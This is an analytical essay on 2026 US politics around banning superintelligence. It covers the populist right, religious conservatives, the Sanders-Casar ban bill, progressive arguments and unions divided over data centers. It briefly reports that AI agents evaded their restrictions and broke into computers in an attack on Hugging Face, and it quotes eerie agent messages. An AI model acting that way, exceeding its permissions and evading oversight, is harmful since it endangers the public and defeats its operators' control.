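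A month later Humans First became a purely conservative group. Kremer said the two sides spoke different languages and that activists have to trust the people they work with. Allen, who wanted to stay outside the parties, left. Many AI safety advocates recommend keeping the issue from belonging to either party. Humans First had tried to do this, but its organizers gave up within weeks of the launch.

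Conservative critics call Humans First astroturf, a fake grassroots movement paid for by rich interests. The Center for AI Safety received more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That foundation grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, and its main backer is Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The critic Jordan Schachtel compared Humans First to an old product in a new wrapper. In *Fake MAGA?*, published in the Daily Wire, Berrien accused the group of using a leftist network to set up its protests.

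Kremer replied that the group had taken no money from Moskovitz and that the center had already spun it off when she joined. She may well be right about Moskovitz. But she joined early in 2026, when the organization was new, and as of the summer it had not repaid the center's loan. She wouldn't say how large the loan was. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, asked Humans First whether it had other funders and got no answer.

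The critics have interests of their own. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI group. Another critic, Nathan Leamer, who compared Kremer to the man who led the storming of the Bastille, speaks for a super PAC network funded by AI investors. They do identify a real weakness, since a movement against technology billionaires is less credible if it owes its start to one. But that doesn't show the anger is fake, because the group's wealthy founders didn't create Republican voters' concern that AI is moving too fast.

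But those voters may not have come for Humans First's original cause. When the group held a national day of protest in the summer, more than 30 people marched in Kenilworth, New Jersey, in heavy rain and wildfire smoke, to try to stop a local data center. Few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name, and some were progressives who had worried about marching with it. The local organizer learned that day that Kremer had helped arrange the January 6 rally. Kremer then announced a bus tour against data centers. It made sense to focus on the issue that drew crowds, but opposition to data centers is weak evidence of demand for a ban on superintelligence.

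### Evangelicals, Catholics and the Institute for Family Studies

Churches could bring members and credibility to the pro-human campaign that *War Room* can't. White evangelicals are among the most reliable Republican voters, and a majority of Catholics chose Trump in 2024. Evangelical and Catholic leaders had been discussing AI for years before Bannon took an interest.

In 2019 dozens of evangelical leaders signed a statement of principles on AI published by the Southern Baptists' public policy arm. The signers held that God gave dominion over creation to humans alone and that nobody should use technology to usurp it, but they welcomed AI as a tool. In May 2025 two pastors close to Trump, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, drew a similar distinction in a letter to him. They wanted fast development of AI that cures diseases, but not of autonomous machines that are smarter than people and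 that nobody knows how to control. The letter was friendly to Trump and to American leadership in AI, which shows how an evangelical could oppose superintelligence without turning against the president.

Catholic leaders have spoken about AI with more authority and at greater length. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025, two days after his election, that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor, and compared it to the industrial revolution. Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. Leo's predecessor, Francis, had asked governments for a binding international treaty on AI, an idea most of the American right would dislike.

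The two most likely Republican contenders for 2028, JD Vance and Marco Rubio, are both Catholic. In an interview with The New York Times in May 2025, Vance said that the American government wasn't equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and that the Church was. But when asked about a pause, he treated the decision about racing China as the government's, and worried that Americans would end up enslaved to Chinese AI if China didn't pause too.

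The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group that promotes marriage and child-rearing, has concentrated on what legislators can do now. It came to AI after years of work on smartphones, social media and pornography. In 2025 it fought the preemption of state AI laws and published polling in which voters opposed preemption by roughly three to one. Its main concern is how technology affects families, especially children. That concern gives it an audience in nearly every Republican legislature, but a state can meet most of its demands by regulating chatbots. Religious conservatives have supplied moral reasons to reject superintelligence, but most of their practical effort has gone into protecting children and the states' power to regulate AI.

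### The argument from human dignity

The pro-human case for a ban has a simple structure:

1. Human beings have a dignity that machines must not usurp.
2. Superintelligence would usurp it.
3. Government may forbid what usurps human dignity.
4. Conservatives should therefore want government to forbid superintelligence.

Hardly anyone on the religious right would deny that people have this dignity, but it is hard to say what it would mean for a machine to usurp it. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican document on AI from January 2025, teaches that a person's worth rests on being created in God's image and doesn't depend on skill or cognitive achievement. If so, a machine could outthink everyone without reducing anyone's worth.

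The argument works better if usurping means ruling. People would lose their proper place if a machine made the decisions that are theirs to make, however well it made them. Sacks or Trump could answer that superintelligence will be a tool and that its owners will stay in charge. One reply is that the owners may lose control of it, but this relies on the doomers' forecast, which Allen doubts. The other is that people will hand over decisions voluntarily, one at a time, because the machine's advice is better and anyone who ignores it will lose to a rival who follows it. This second reply does not depend on the machine escaping control, and it is closer to what Allen fears. But people can surrender their judgment to ordinary AI too, so the same reasoning would support limits on far more than superintelligence.

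Conservatives already accept that government may forbid some things on these grounds. Many support laws against assisted suicide, and federal law has banned the sale of human organs since 1984, even when buyer and seller both consent. But in those cases it is fairly clear which act is wrong and who commits it. Training a model is a long series of calculations, none of which degrades anybody by itself. A legislator would have to set a limit on capability and defend it.

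Enforcing limits on AI conflicts with the right's distrust of regulation, because somebody has to inspect the data centers and decide which models exceed the limits. In 2017 Bannon said the Trump administration was fighting for the "deconstruction of the administrative state", but he now wants a federal approval process for software. He can reply that this is national defense, as with nuclear material, and many conservatives would accept the comparison. They might be less willing to accept it if they pictured a Democratic president's appointees running the process. A flat ban would leave those appointees less discretion than the approval process he has promoted.

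Treaties are a harder problem. An American ban without a Chinese one is open to the objection that China would win the race, and a Chinese ban that nobody checks is worthless. Checking would mean foreign inspectors, or at least foreign monitoring equipment, in American data centers, which nationalists would hate. Bannon's quarantine is meant to avoid this. If cutting off chips slowed China enough, America could slow down safely without trusting Beijing. Chip controls can delay China, but they can't make a permanent ban safe, because China makes its own chips and has every reason to make more. Bannon would eventually have to choose between the ban he signed on to and his refusal to bargain with the Communist Party.

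The right also distrusts warnings from AI companies, and the people on *War Room* distrust those companies more than most. Bannon treats the warnings as a confession that the companies' products might kill people, which people can act on without liking the companies. Sacks treats the same warnings as a sales pitch for rules that suit the biggest firms. The dignity argument doesn't depend on the warnings, because a Christian can believe that machines shouldn't rule people without a forecast from Dario Amodei. But without such forecasts, the argument doesn't give people a reason to act this year.

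None of these objections prevents a conservative from supporting a ban. The worldview gives Bannon's side a better reason to forbid superintelligence than most of the Republican Party has, but much less guidance on how to enforce the ban.

### Influence over Republican nominations

At the start of 2026, Bannon's side seemed to outnumber its rivals for Trump's attention. *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House's AI Divide With Steve Bannon* (Perrotta, 2026) recounts that a White House correspondent told Bannon on his show that four coalitions were competing over AI policy and that three had united against the investors who wanted to go faster. The investors still won most of the arguments. A month after the letter asked for mandatory testing and approval, Trump set up a voluntary testing system. In September, the day before Bannon called for executive action, Trump called the danger a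 hoax.

The populist right had more success in 2025, when it helped stop Congress from overriding state AI laws, but it has not yet gotten Congress to pass a new restriction on frontier AI.

To control a party's position, a faction usually has to be able to end politicians' careers, as the Tea Party could. In 2010 its activists helped deny Senator Robert Bennett of Utah renomination, and the Tea Party Express, a group that Kremer had led, backed the challenger who beat Senator Lisa Murkowski in Alaska's Republican primary. Murkowski kept her seat through a write-in campaign, but her colleagues noticed that she had lost the primary. It is hard to name a Republican who lost a nomination in 2026 for being too friendly to AI companies.

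Money is part of the reason. Gage (2026) found in *The AI factions* that the populists around Trump had no political committee of their own spending on AI. Republicans who wanted help from safety advocates could get it from a network that Anthropic had funded. The network's Democrats won in the general election, but most of its Republicans lost. Those losses came in a Democratic wave, so they are weak evidence of how voters judged the candidates' views on AI. But if a Republican attacks AI billionaires with an AI company's money, his opponent can easily make an ad about it.

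Loyalty to Trump is the other reason. Kremer's strategy depends on persuading him. "I know the president can be moved on issues," she told Transformer, and the May letter praised his leadership. This approach offers access, but Trump has little to fear from people who will support him whatever he decides. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had opposed preemption in 2025, broke with him that autumn, mainly over other matters. He withdrew his endorsement, and she left Congress in January 2026.

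The wing may have more influence in 2028, when Republicans will choose a nominee without Trump on the ballot. Bannon can now say that he predicted the 2026 defeat. He can't show that AI caused it, but a candidate who needs an issue to use against Vance may make that argument anyway. Such a candidate could appeal to *War Room* viewers, churchgoers and people fighting data centers by promising to require AI companies to get federal approval, without mentioning a ban on superintelligence.

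## Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar and the bill to ban superintelligence

Steve Bannon signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and two politicians on the left, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, have written a bill to ban it. Sanders, who is 85, has run twice for the Democratic presidential nomination. Casar, a former labor organizer, chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in the House. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon's post alarmed Congress, and introduced it on September 23.

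### What the bill would ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government, even if it is mediocre at most things but very good at hacking and persuasion.

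Some of this wording resembles Josh Hawley's 2025 Senate testing bill, which also covers AI that people could "easily" modify. But Hawley's definition requires a system to have every characteristic on a list, and he only wanted the government to study such systems, while Sanders and Casar would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying them.

They would also pause the development of "advanced" AI, meaning any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, according to *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026). That is a tenth of Hawley's threshold and about half of what the research group Epoch AI has estimated OpenAI used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules.

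The bill's sponsors call the pause temporary, but it has no fixed end. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002, and it opened within months because it absorbed existing agencies. An AI department would have much less to absorb, and federal rules often take more than a year to write, so the pause could easily last two years. A president who disliked the pause could end it sooner by hiring quickly and approving weak rules.

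The third prohibition may be the most far-reaching. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include a system's ability to hack into computers, deceive people, help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or modify its own functions. The ban also covers companies' internal use of unreleased models, which Hawley's bill does not.

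People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which Common Dreams explains as losing the right to do business.

### How the law would treat a new model

If the bill became law, a company couldn't use 5 × 10²⁶ operations, fifty times the threshold, to train a successor to its best model during the pause. This would apply however well its previous model did on safety tests, because the law would forbid the training itself.

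Two years later the department's rules are in place. The company now needs a federal charter and must submit a plan before development begins, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials accept the plan and monitor the training. Partway through, testers find that the model can do most of the work of the company's own research engineers. This ability is the first precursor trait, so the company can't sell the model or use it internally to build the next one.

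The department can supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so the company might try to train this one out. That would be hard, because AI research relies largely on the same skills as programming and mathematics. If the company succeeded, it would still need final approval before releasing the model to the public. If the model turned out to be superintelligent, the department would supervise its destruction.

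The bill goes beyond frontier rules even after the pause ends. Its ban on precursor traits would probably work as a permanent halt on general models, because a general model that keeps getting better at everything except research, hacking and deception may not be possible. Companies could still build AI that predicts the shapes of proteins or reads X-rays. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

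### Whether models already on sale would be illegal

The summary sets a lower bar for superintelligence than the usual definition. "Match" lowers it to roughly human level, and "a broad range" of tasks is far fewer than all of them. A model that writes, translates, programs and passes professional exams as well as a typical graduate might already qualify. The bill itself seems stricter. According to Stan, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to count as superintelligence, but that doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

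The precursor traits are a bigger problem for models already on sale. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes most regulation, found the best evidence in the sponsors' own press release. Sanders and Casar wrote that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill forbids both abilities. If the sponsors described the models correctly, their bill would make those models illegal, even though Casar told reporters it would not pause all AI.

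The word "possess" could extend the problem to ordinary users, because someone who downloads an open-weight model with a forbidden trait has a copy on their laptop. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, and recklessness usually means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids, so prosecutors would need a much clearer account of when a model "greatly" accelerates research.

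Supporters can reply that every version of a ban has this difficulty. Computing operations are easy to count but measure danger poorly, because developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing. The danger comes from capabilities, which are hard to define and test. The bill sensibly uses both measures, but it sets both thresholds low. Congress could fix much of this by raising the thresholds and exempting existing models, but the sponsors would then have to say how much more capable they are willing to let AI become.

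### Who has endorsed the ban

Sanders and Casar named no other cosponsors and no endorsing organizations in their September 3 announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). No Republican has joined them. Dozens of lawmakers had signed an August letter in which Casar demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins, but signing a request for information is much safer than sponsoring a bill that threatens engineers with prison.

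Some of the bill's first endorsements came from inside the AI industry. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes statements of support from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, who was not speaking for Google, thought the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These endorsements help to counter the claim that the bill's supporters don't understand the technology, but they don't add votes in Congress.

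The Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the bipartisan kill switch bill, declined to endorse the ban. Its head, Brendan Steinhauser, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He didn't name a provision he would drop. Steinhauser is a longtime Republican strategist from Texas, and three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi to end the AI race. If the Alliance won't promote the ban to Republicans, there is no obvious organization that will.

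Progressives don't all agree either. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley and helped lead Sanders's 2020 campaign, responded that week by calling for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". Such an agreement could be a first step toward a ban or an alternative to one.

Sanders wants to settle the matter during the next presidential race. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said, according to Wu (2026) in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. He is unusually free to press the demand because he built his presidential campaigns on small donations, which leaves AI companies little money to withhold from him, and his Senate term runs until January 2031. Polls of Democratic voters are also encouraging. But other Democrats who might want to join him could still lose donations from AI companies.

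### The ban and China

The bill would commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence and using export controls to keep anyone else from building it. The American ban would not depend on those agreements. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement.

Sanders's model is the nuclear diplomacy of the 1980s. He told Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", had understood that he needed to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. Reagan's example is good evidence that a Republican president can make such a deal, but it doesn't support the US stopping first. Reagan put new missiles in Europe and gave them up only when the Soviet Union agreed to destroy its own and let inspectors check.

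While America leads, pausing first for a year or two would give Chinese developers fewer new methods to copy and might persuade Beijing that Washington was serious. But neither advantage justifies a permanent ban without a treaty.

### From data centers to public ownership to a ban

The superintelligence ban was Sanders's third major AI bill of 2026. On March 25 he introduced a data center moratorium, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York led the effort in the House. Dahlkamp and Brugger (2026) report in *Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar call for ban on artificial superintelligence* that Sanders had been the first member of Congress to call for such a moratorium. The official text lists only Sanders as introducing the bill (U.S. Senate, 2026). The moratorium would stop construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. The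 bill would also bar exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections.

The moratorium is partly a way to force a vote. AI companies normally benefit when Congress does nothing, but under this bill they would need Congress to act before they could build more data centers. Existing data centers could keep running, so companies could continue to train models in them.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez emphasized different dangers. The bill's findings, summarized in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quote Elon Musk's comparison of AI to "summoning the demon" and Dario Amodei's worry about humanity receiving "almost unimaginable power". Ocasio-Cortez's statement in *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction* cited government surveillance of Americans, sexual deepfakes of women and children, and higher electricity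 bills. She spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", but all her examples were things AI was already doing.

In June, Sanders proposed that the public should own half of the AI industry. According to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in stock into a public fund. The president would choose a seven-member commission from names supplied by Congress, subject to Senate confirmation, and the commission would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions. An annual payout of 5% from a $7 trillion fund would be about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for every American. According to Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue. An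 analyst called the idea "nutty", and the bill had no cosponsors at that point.

Casar's bill with Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, aims to protect workers. A company could honor those protections and still train a stronger model. Of the four proposals, only the superintelligence ban directly forbids developing more capable AI.

### Whether progressives want a halt or public ownership

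The bills rest on the belief that a few very rich people shouldn't decide the future of AI. Sanders calls those people oligarchs. Casar wants Democrats to be "AI populists" who side with workers against an industry that he says will "make a few billionaires into trillionaires". Sanders's *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5% of respondents thought that people or organizations representing their interests were leading AI development.

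If the trouble with AI is that billionaires own it, the obvious remedy is to change the owners, tax them or break up their companies, rather than to halt AI development. A publicly owned laboratory could build superintelligence too. Sanders seemed to accept this in June, when he wanted the public to be able both to "slow it down" and to use the profits for health care, education and housing.

The wealth fund could even make a halt harder to pass. Much of the $7 trillion depends on investors' hopes for future models, so a ban on those models would cut the fund's value. Members of Congress who voted for the ban would be voting to shrink everyone's annual check. Alaska, which Sanders's office cites as a model, pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue, and politicians of both parties there defend drilling. Sanders's office notes that the companies would bear any loss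 if share prices fell. The government would lose nothing it had paid for, but voters would still notice the smaller payment.

Concern about concentrated power is a stronger argument for a ban if it extends to the government, because progressives then have a good reason to oppose the state building superintelligence too. Superintelligence might give whoever controlled it power over everyone else, and few progressives would trust Trump with that. Public ownership would put the technology under a commission nominated by the president, and a later Congress could weaken the limits on whom the president could choose.

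Precaution is a more direct reason for a halt. It requires the maker of a dangerous product to show that it is safe, instead of requiring the public to prove harm. Casar complained that cutting-edge AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", but that comparison supports licensing, since cities let food trucks operate subject to inspection. Sanders's image of a driver who has to brake because the car is racing toward a cliff supports a stop. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have also conceded part of the principle. The September announcement quotes their earlier promises to stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards, though the proposed ban on superintelligence has no such condition.

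The party's progressive wing has tried to ban a technology before. In 2020 Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced bills to ban fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking rock underground. Their support for a ban didn't conflict with a distrust of regulators, as it does on the populist right. But the party didn't follow them. Joe Biden promised throughout that autumn not to ban fracking, largely because he needed to win Pennsylvania. Kamala Harris, who had supported a ban in 2019, dropped that position when she ran in 2024. The progressive worldview clearly allows for halting a technology, but the Democratic Party can still nominate a candidate who won't propose a halt, even if it admires the politicians who do.

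### The left's suspicion that extinction talk is hype

Many left-wing critics of AI used to regard warnings of extinction as advertising. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, who had written a well-known critique of language models, objected that such warnings exaggerated what the systems could do. They argued that the real harms were worker exploitation, data theft and the concentration of power, and that talk of a future apocalypse distracted people from them. The suspicion that the warnings were advertising came to look reasonable after Sam Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May and Time reported a month later that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI law.

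One of the two parts of the hype argument is that AI is much weaker than its makers pretend. That was always hard to reconcile with the fear of mass unemployment, because weak software couldn't replace most office workers. Sanders had been warning about job losses for some time, so he already believed that AI was powerful and only had to accept that it might also be uncontrollable.

The attack on Hugging Face made that easier because it had a victim and a written record. People could read about agents evading their restrictions without having to accept a forecast about the end of the decade. According to Sanders's office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. The attack fits a story familiar on the left, in which a careless company endangers the public and regulators are absent.

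Sanders's language changed over the summer. When he introduced the wealth fund in June, he listed threats to jobs, privacy and mental health. In September he called AI "an existential threat to humanity", according to Reason. The findings of his March bill had already included the executives' darkest predictions as supporting evidence, but by September he had made the danger to humanity his main argument.

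The other part of the hype argument, that companies use frightening predictions for their own benefit, is still plausible. David Karpf made a version of it after Amodei's essay in September. But it is a better argument against licenses than against a ban. Amodei opposes a ban, so a progressive can support one without helping him.

A skeptic might still object that Sanders and Casar's announcement quotes agents' messages that sound like science fiction, such as "We should obey collective" and "Sacrifice rational". Language models learn from human writing, including science fiction, so eerie phrases are weak evidence of what a system will do, much weaker than the attack itself.

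### Casar's narrower ban

After the election, Casar started to promote a narrower proposal, a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), which is the use of AI to build better AI. He posted "Ban RSI" in early November. The day before, according to *Reason*, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that AI's contribution to research explained most of the acceleration. Casar said on the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against RSI would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans.

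He has a reasonable chance of finding some. Hawley's witness Daniel Kokotajlo had called for shifting computing power away from automated AI research, and even Amodei wants a limit on how fast AI improves itself. A short bill would also not need a new cabinet department, which many Republicans would reject outright.

But a skinny bill might not halt AI development. If it banned only automated research, a company could still have people design the next model and train it on more powerful computers. Progress would slow, perhaps a lot, but it would continue. The bill would also be hard to draft, because AI companies already use their models to write code and run experiments. When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it.

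## Labor unions between job protection and data center construction

Greg Casar wants Democrats to take the workers' side against the AI industry, but when he and Bernie Sanders announced their ban on superintelligence, they named no union that supported it. Many union members could lose their jobs to AI, while many others earn good wages building the data centers it runs on. Most unions support Democrats, so the party faces the same conflict, and some Republicans hope to win over the members who feel threatened.

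### What unions have asked for

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions with nearly 15 million members, set out its position on AI at its June 2026 convention in *Resolution 7* (2026). Delegates called for stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection, and a voice for workers in AI research. They wanted employers to negotiate with unions over any AI they bring into the workplace. They also said workers should decide "how and whether" AI is developed. The word "whether" could justify a halt to development, but none of the resolution's eight principles comes close to calling for one. The delegates described AI products as "unproven" and often "fundamentally flawed", which is nearly the opposite of the fear that AI will soon be smarter than humans.

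The federation has taken this campaign to the states. It wants laws against using AI to spy on workers or to make health care decisions without human oversight, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). California's unions got a bill through the legislature in 2025 that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire someone, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. The AFL-CIO and 29 national labor organizations also fought preemption that year to protect state laws, mainly those covering the workplace (TTD, *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*).

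The Teamsters, who have 1.3 million members and don't belong to the AFL-CIO, called preemption a "power grab by Big Tech", according to Tech Policy Press' *How Major Labor Unions Are Positioning on AI*. Their main concern is driverless vehicles. Their president, Sean O'Brien, wants a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* (2026) reported that the union's California branch was suing the state over rules that let companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks. The companies argue that once machines are safer, they should replace human drivers, who kill and injure too many people. R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) accuses the union of abandoning its history of adapting to new technology.

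Requiring a safety operator in driverless trucks would remove most of the reason to buy them, so it would nearly ban one use of AI. But it would not limit which models AI companies could train.

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), with nearly 2 million members, has negotiated directly with the AI companies. In 2025, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic put up $23 million for an academy where the union trains teachers to use AI. In September 2026, after months of talks with Microsoft, AFT (2026) announced a standard with legally enforceable protections for schools. Some teachers want more. CalMatters' *Why California teachers want a statewide pause on AI in classrooms* (2026) makes the case for pausing the use of AI in schools until teachers have training and the state has stronger privacy rules. The pause would not apply to AI development.

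Screen actors and writers won their main protections against AI in the strikes of 2023. Studios can't make writers use AI, and they must get an actor's consent to create a digital replica and pay for it. Nurses have won contracts that forbid hospitals from replacing nurses' clinical judgment with AI.

### Which unions have endorsed a halt

A few unions have endorsed a halt, though mostly in ways that required little of them. The AFT, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute all signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. One of its 33 points is the same conditional ban on superintelligence that Steve Bannon signed in 2025. A union could sign such a long list for its points on jobs or children. Three months after the declaration appeared, the AFL-CIO's convention adopted AI principles that don't mention superintelligence.

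Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, has gone furthest. In May 2026 she still declined to support even a data center moratorium. By September, according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'*, she was calling warnings that rogue AI agents could extinguish humanity "no longer the stuff of science fiction". On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on developing or deploying frontier AI that poses "potentially catastrophic or existential risks" until independently verified safeguards exist. She also wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement, as Casar's narrower bill would.

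Her wording doesn't specify who decides which systems are that dangerous. She also spoke in her own name ("I am calling for"), which commits the union less than a convention vote would. Still, she leads one of the largest unions in the Democratic coalition, and the pause she asked for would apply to companies whose money her union had accepted.

Two other unions support a halt indirectly, by endorsing a bill. National Nurses United's *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) backs the Sanders bill of that name and describes it as "a pause on A.I. development". The American Association of University Professors, an AFT affiliate, has also endorsed the bill, citing the safety of "humanity" as one reason.

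| What unions or their leaders asked for | Who asked | Kind of demand |
|---|---|---|
| A prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe | AFT, SAG-AFTRA, AFL-CIO Tech Institute | Halt |
| A pause on dangerous frontier AI and a ban on self-improvement | Randi Weingarten | Halt |
| No new data centers until Congress protects the public | National Nurses United, AAUP | Moratorium that would also slow frontier AI |
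| Safety tests and a shutdown ability for the largest models | SAG-AFTRA | Frontier rules |
| Human operators in driverless vehicles | Teamsters | Limit on visible effects |
| Bargaining over AI and limits on surveillance at work | AFL-CIO | Limit on visible effects |

The entry under frontier rules dates from 2024, when SAG-AFTRA asked Newsom to sign a California bill on catastrophic risk, which he vetoed. Unions have shown less interest than members of Congress in audits and kill switches, which makes sense because a model that passes every safety test can still put actors out of work.

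### The building trades and data centers

North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), a coalition of 14 construction unions, represents more than 3 million workers in the United States and Canada. Its members need the work that data centers bring. Excluding data centers, private nonresidential construction fell by nearly 8% in the year to June 2026, according to *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). In July, data center spending reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all the growth in that sector.

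Figures for jobs are vaguer. According to the AFL-CIO's resolution, tens of thousands of union members work on data centers and in their supply chains. In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has taken on hundreds of apprentices because of data centers. Tens of thousands is a small part of 3 million, but construction workers move from one project to the next, and many of them have few other large projects to move to. Running a data center also takes far fewer people than building one, so the trades depend on companies continuing to build.

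The unions and the companies have turned this common interest into formal agreements. NABTU announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March 2026, and in April a labor agreement for a campus that OpenAI and Oracle are building in Michigan. The electricians' and plumbers' unions later joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a partnership to fight moratoria, Bomey reported. In return, the companies get political help from union members, who attend council meetings and talk to local lawmakers about unpopular projects. "It's helpful to have us in the room," NABTU's chief of staff, Mike Monroe, said in Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026).

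### The fight over the moratorium

Sanders's data center moratorium bill divided unions. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) describes about half a dozen union leaders standing beside him in April to attack "AI oligarchs". Only the two from the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported a slowdown, and the flight attendants hadn't formally endorsed the bill. In May the IBEW told its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on building data centers.

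The AFL-CIO settled its position in June on terms that suited the building trades. Delegates passed a resolution demanding that companies build data centers with union labor and pay a fair share of energy and water costs, but they did not call for a moratorium. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, thought the resolution fell short. Weingarten had said in May that her union was deferring to the federation.

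Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of Local 26, then argued in The New York Times that people who want to keep banking online, streaming movies and talking to chatbots should support data centers. Tyler Turner, the president of a union of office workers, replied in The Guardian that labor must unite against the centers because of the technology they make possible. Slaiman's argument is weaker than it looks because people streamed movies well before the AI boom and could still do so without another campus for training frontier models. But Turner was asking electricians to give up work they have now to protect office jobs that AI might not take.

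The trades' statements are about construction and hardly address what companies may train. An electrician could in principle oppose a moratorium and support a ban on superintelligence, because today's models need data centers too. But OpenAI and its rivals are borrowing and building on the expectation of much better models. If Congress banned those models, investors would probably cancel many of the projects, and the trades would probably realize this before the vote.

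### What the split means for the two parties

The Democrats can't adopt a data center moratorium without fighting some of their oldest allies. E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* describes unions pushing back against the Democrats they usually support. In July, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House committee that handles most technology bills, backed a national moratorium. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union, UA, complained in *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) that he had "blindsided allies and opponents alike". MultiState reported that New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed a statewide moratorium by executive order the same month.

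The building trades can make it politically risky for Democrats to back a moratorium, but they can't always prevent one. They couldn't save the Keystone XL oil pipeline, which they wanted for its jobs. Barack Obama rejected it in 2015 and Joe Biden canceled its permit in 2021, and the building trades endorsed the Democratic nominee for president again in 2024. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that the AFL-CIO eventually found a way to handle its divisions over climate change, but that AI is harder because "the actual technology is the threat".

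Democrats also have a compromise that requires no halt. In January 2026, NABTU (2026) praised a bill by Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, that sets labor standards for building data centers. A Democrat can promise union wages to construction workers and bargaining rights to workers who fear AI, and neither promise would slow frontier development.

Republicans who court unions have concentrated on the Teamsters, and Josh Hawley has done so longer than most. In 2018 he supported right-to-work laws, which let employees in unionized workplaces refuse to pay union fees, but he has since come to oppose a national version. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien praised him at the Republican convention in July 2024. In March 2025 Hawley introduced a bill the Teamsters wanted, which would make employers agree on a union's first contract sooner.

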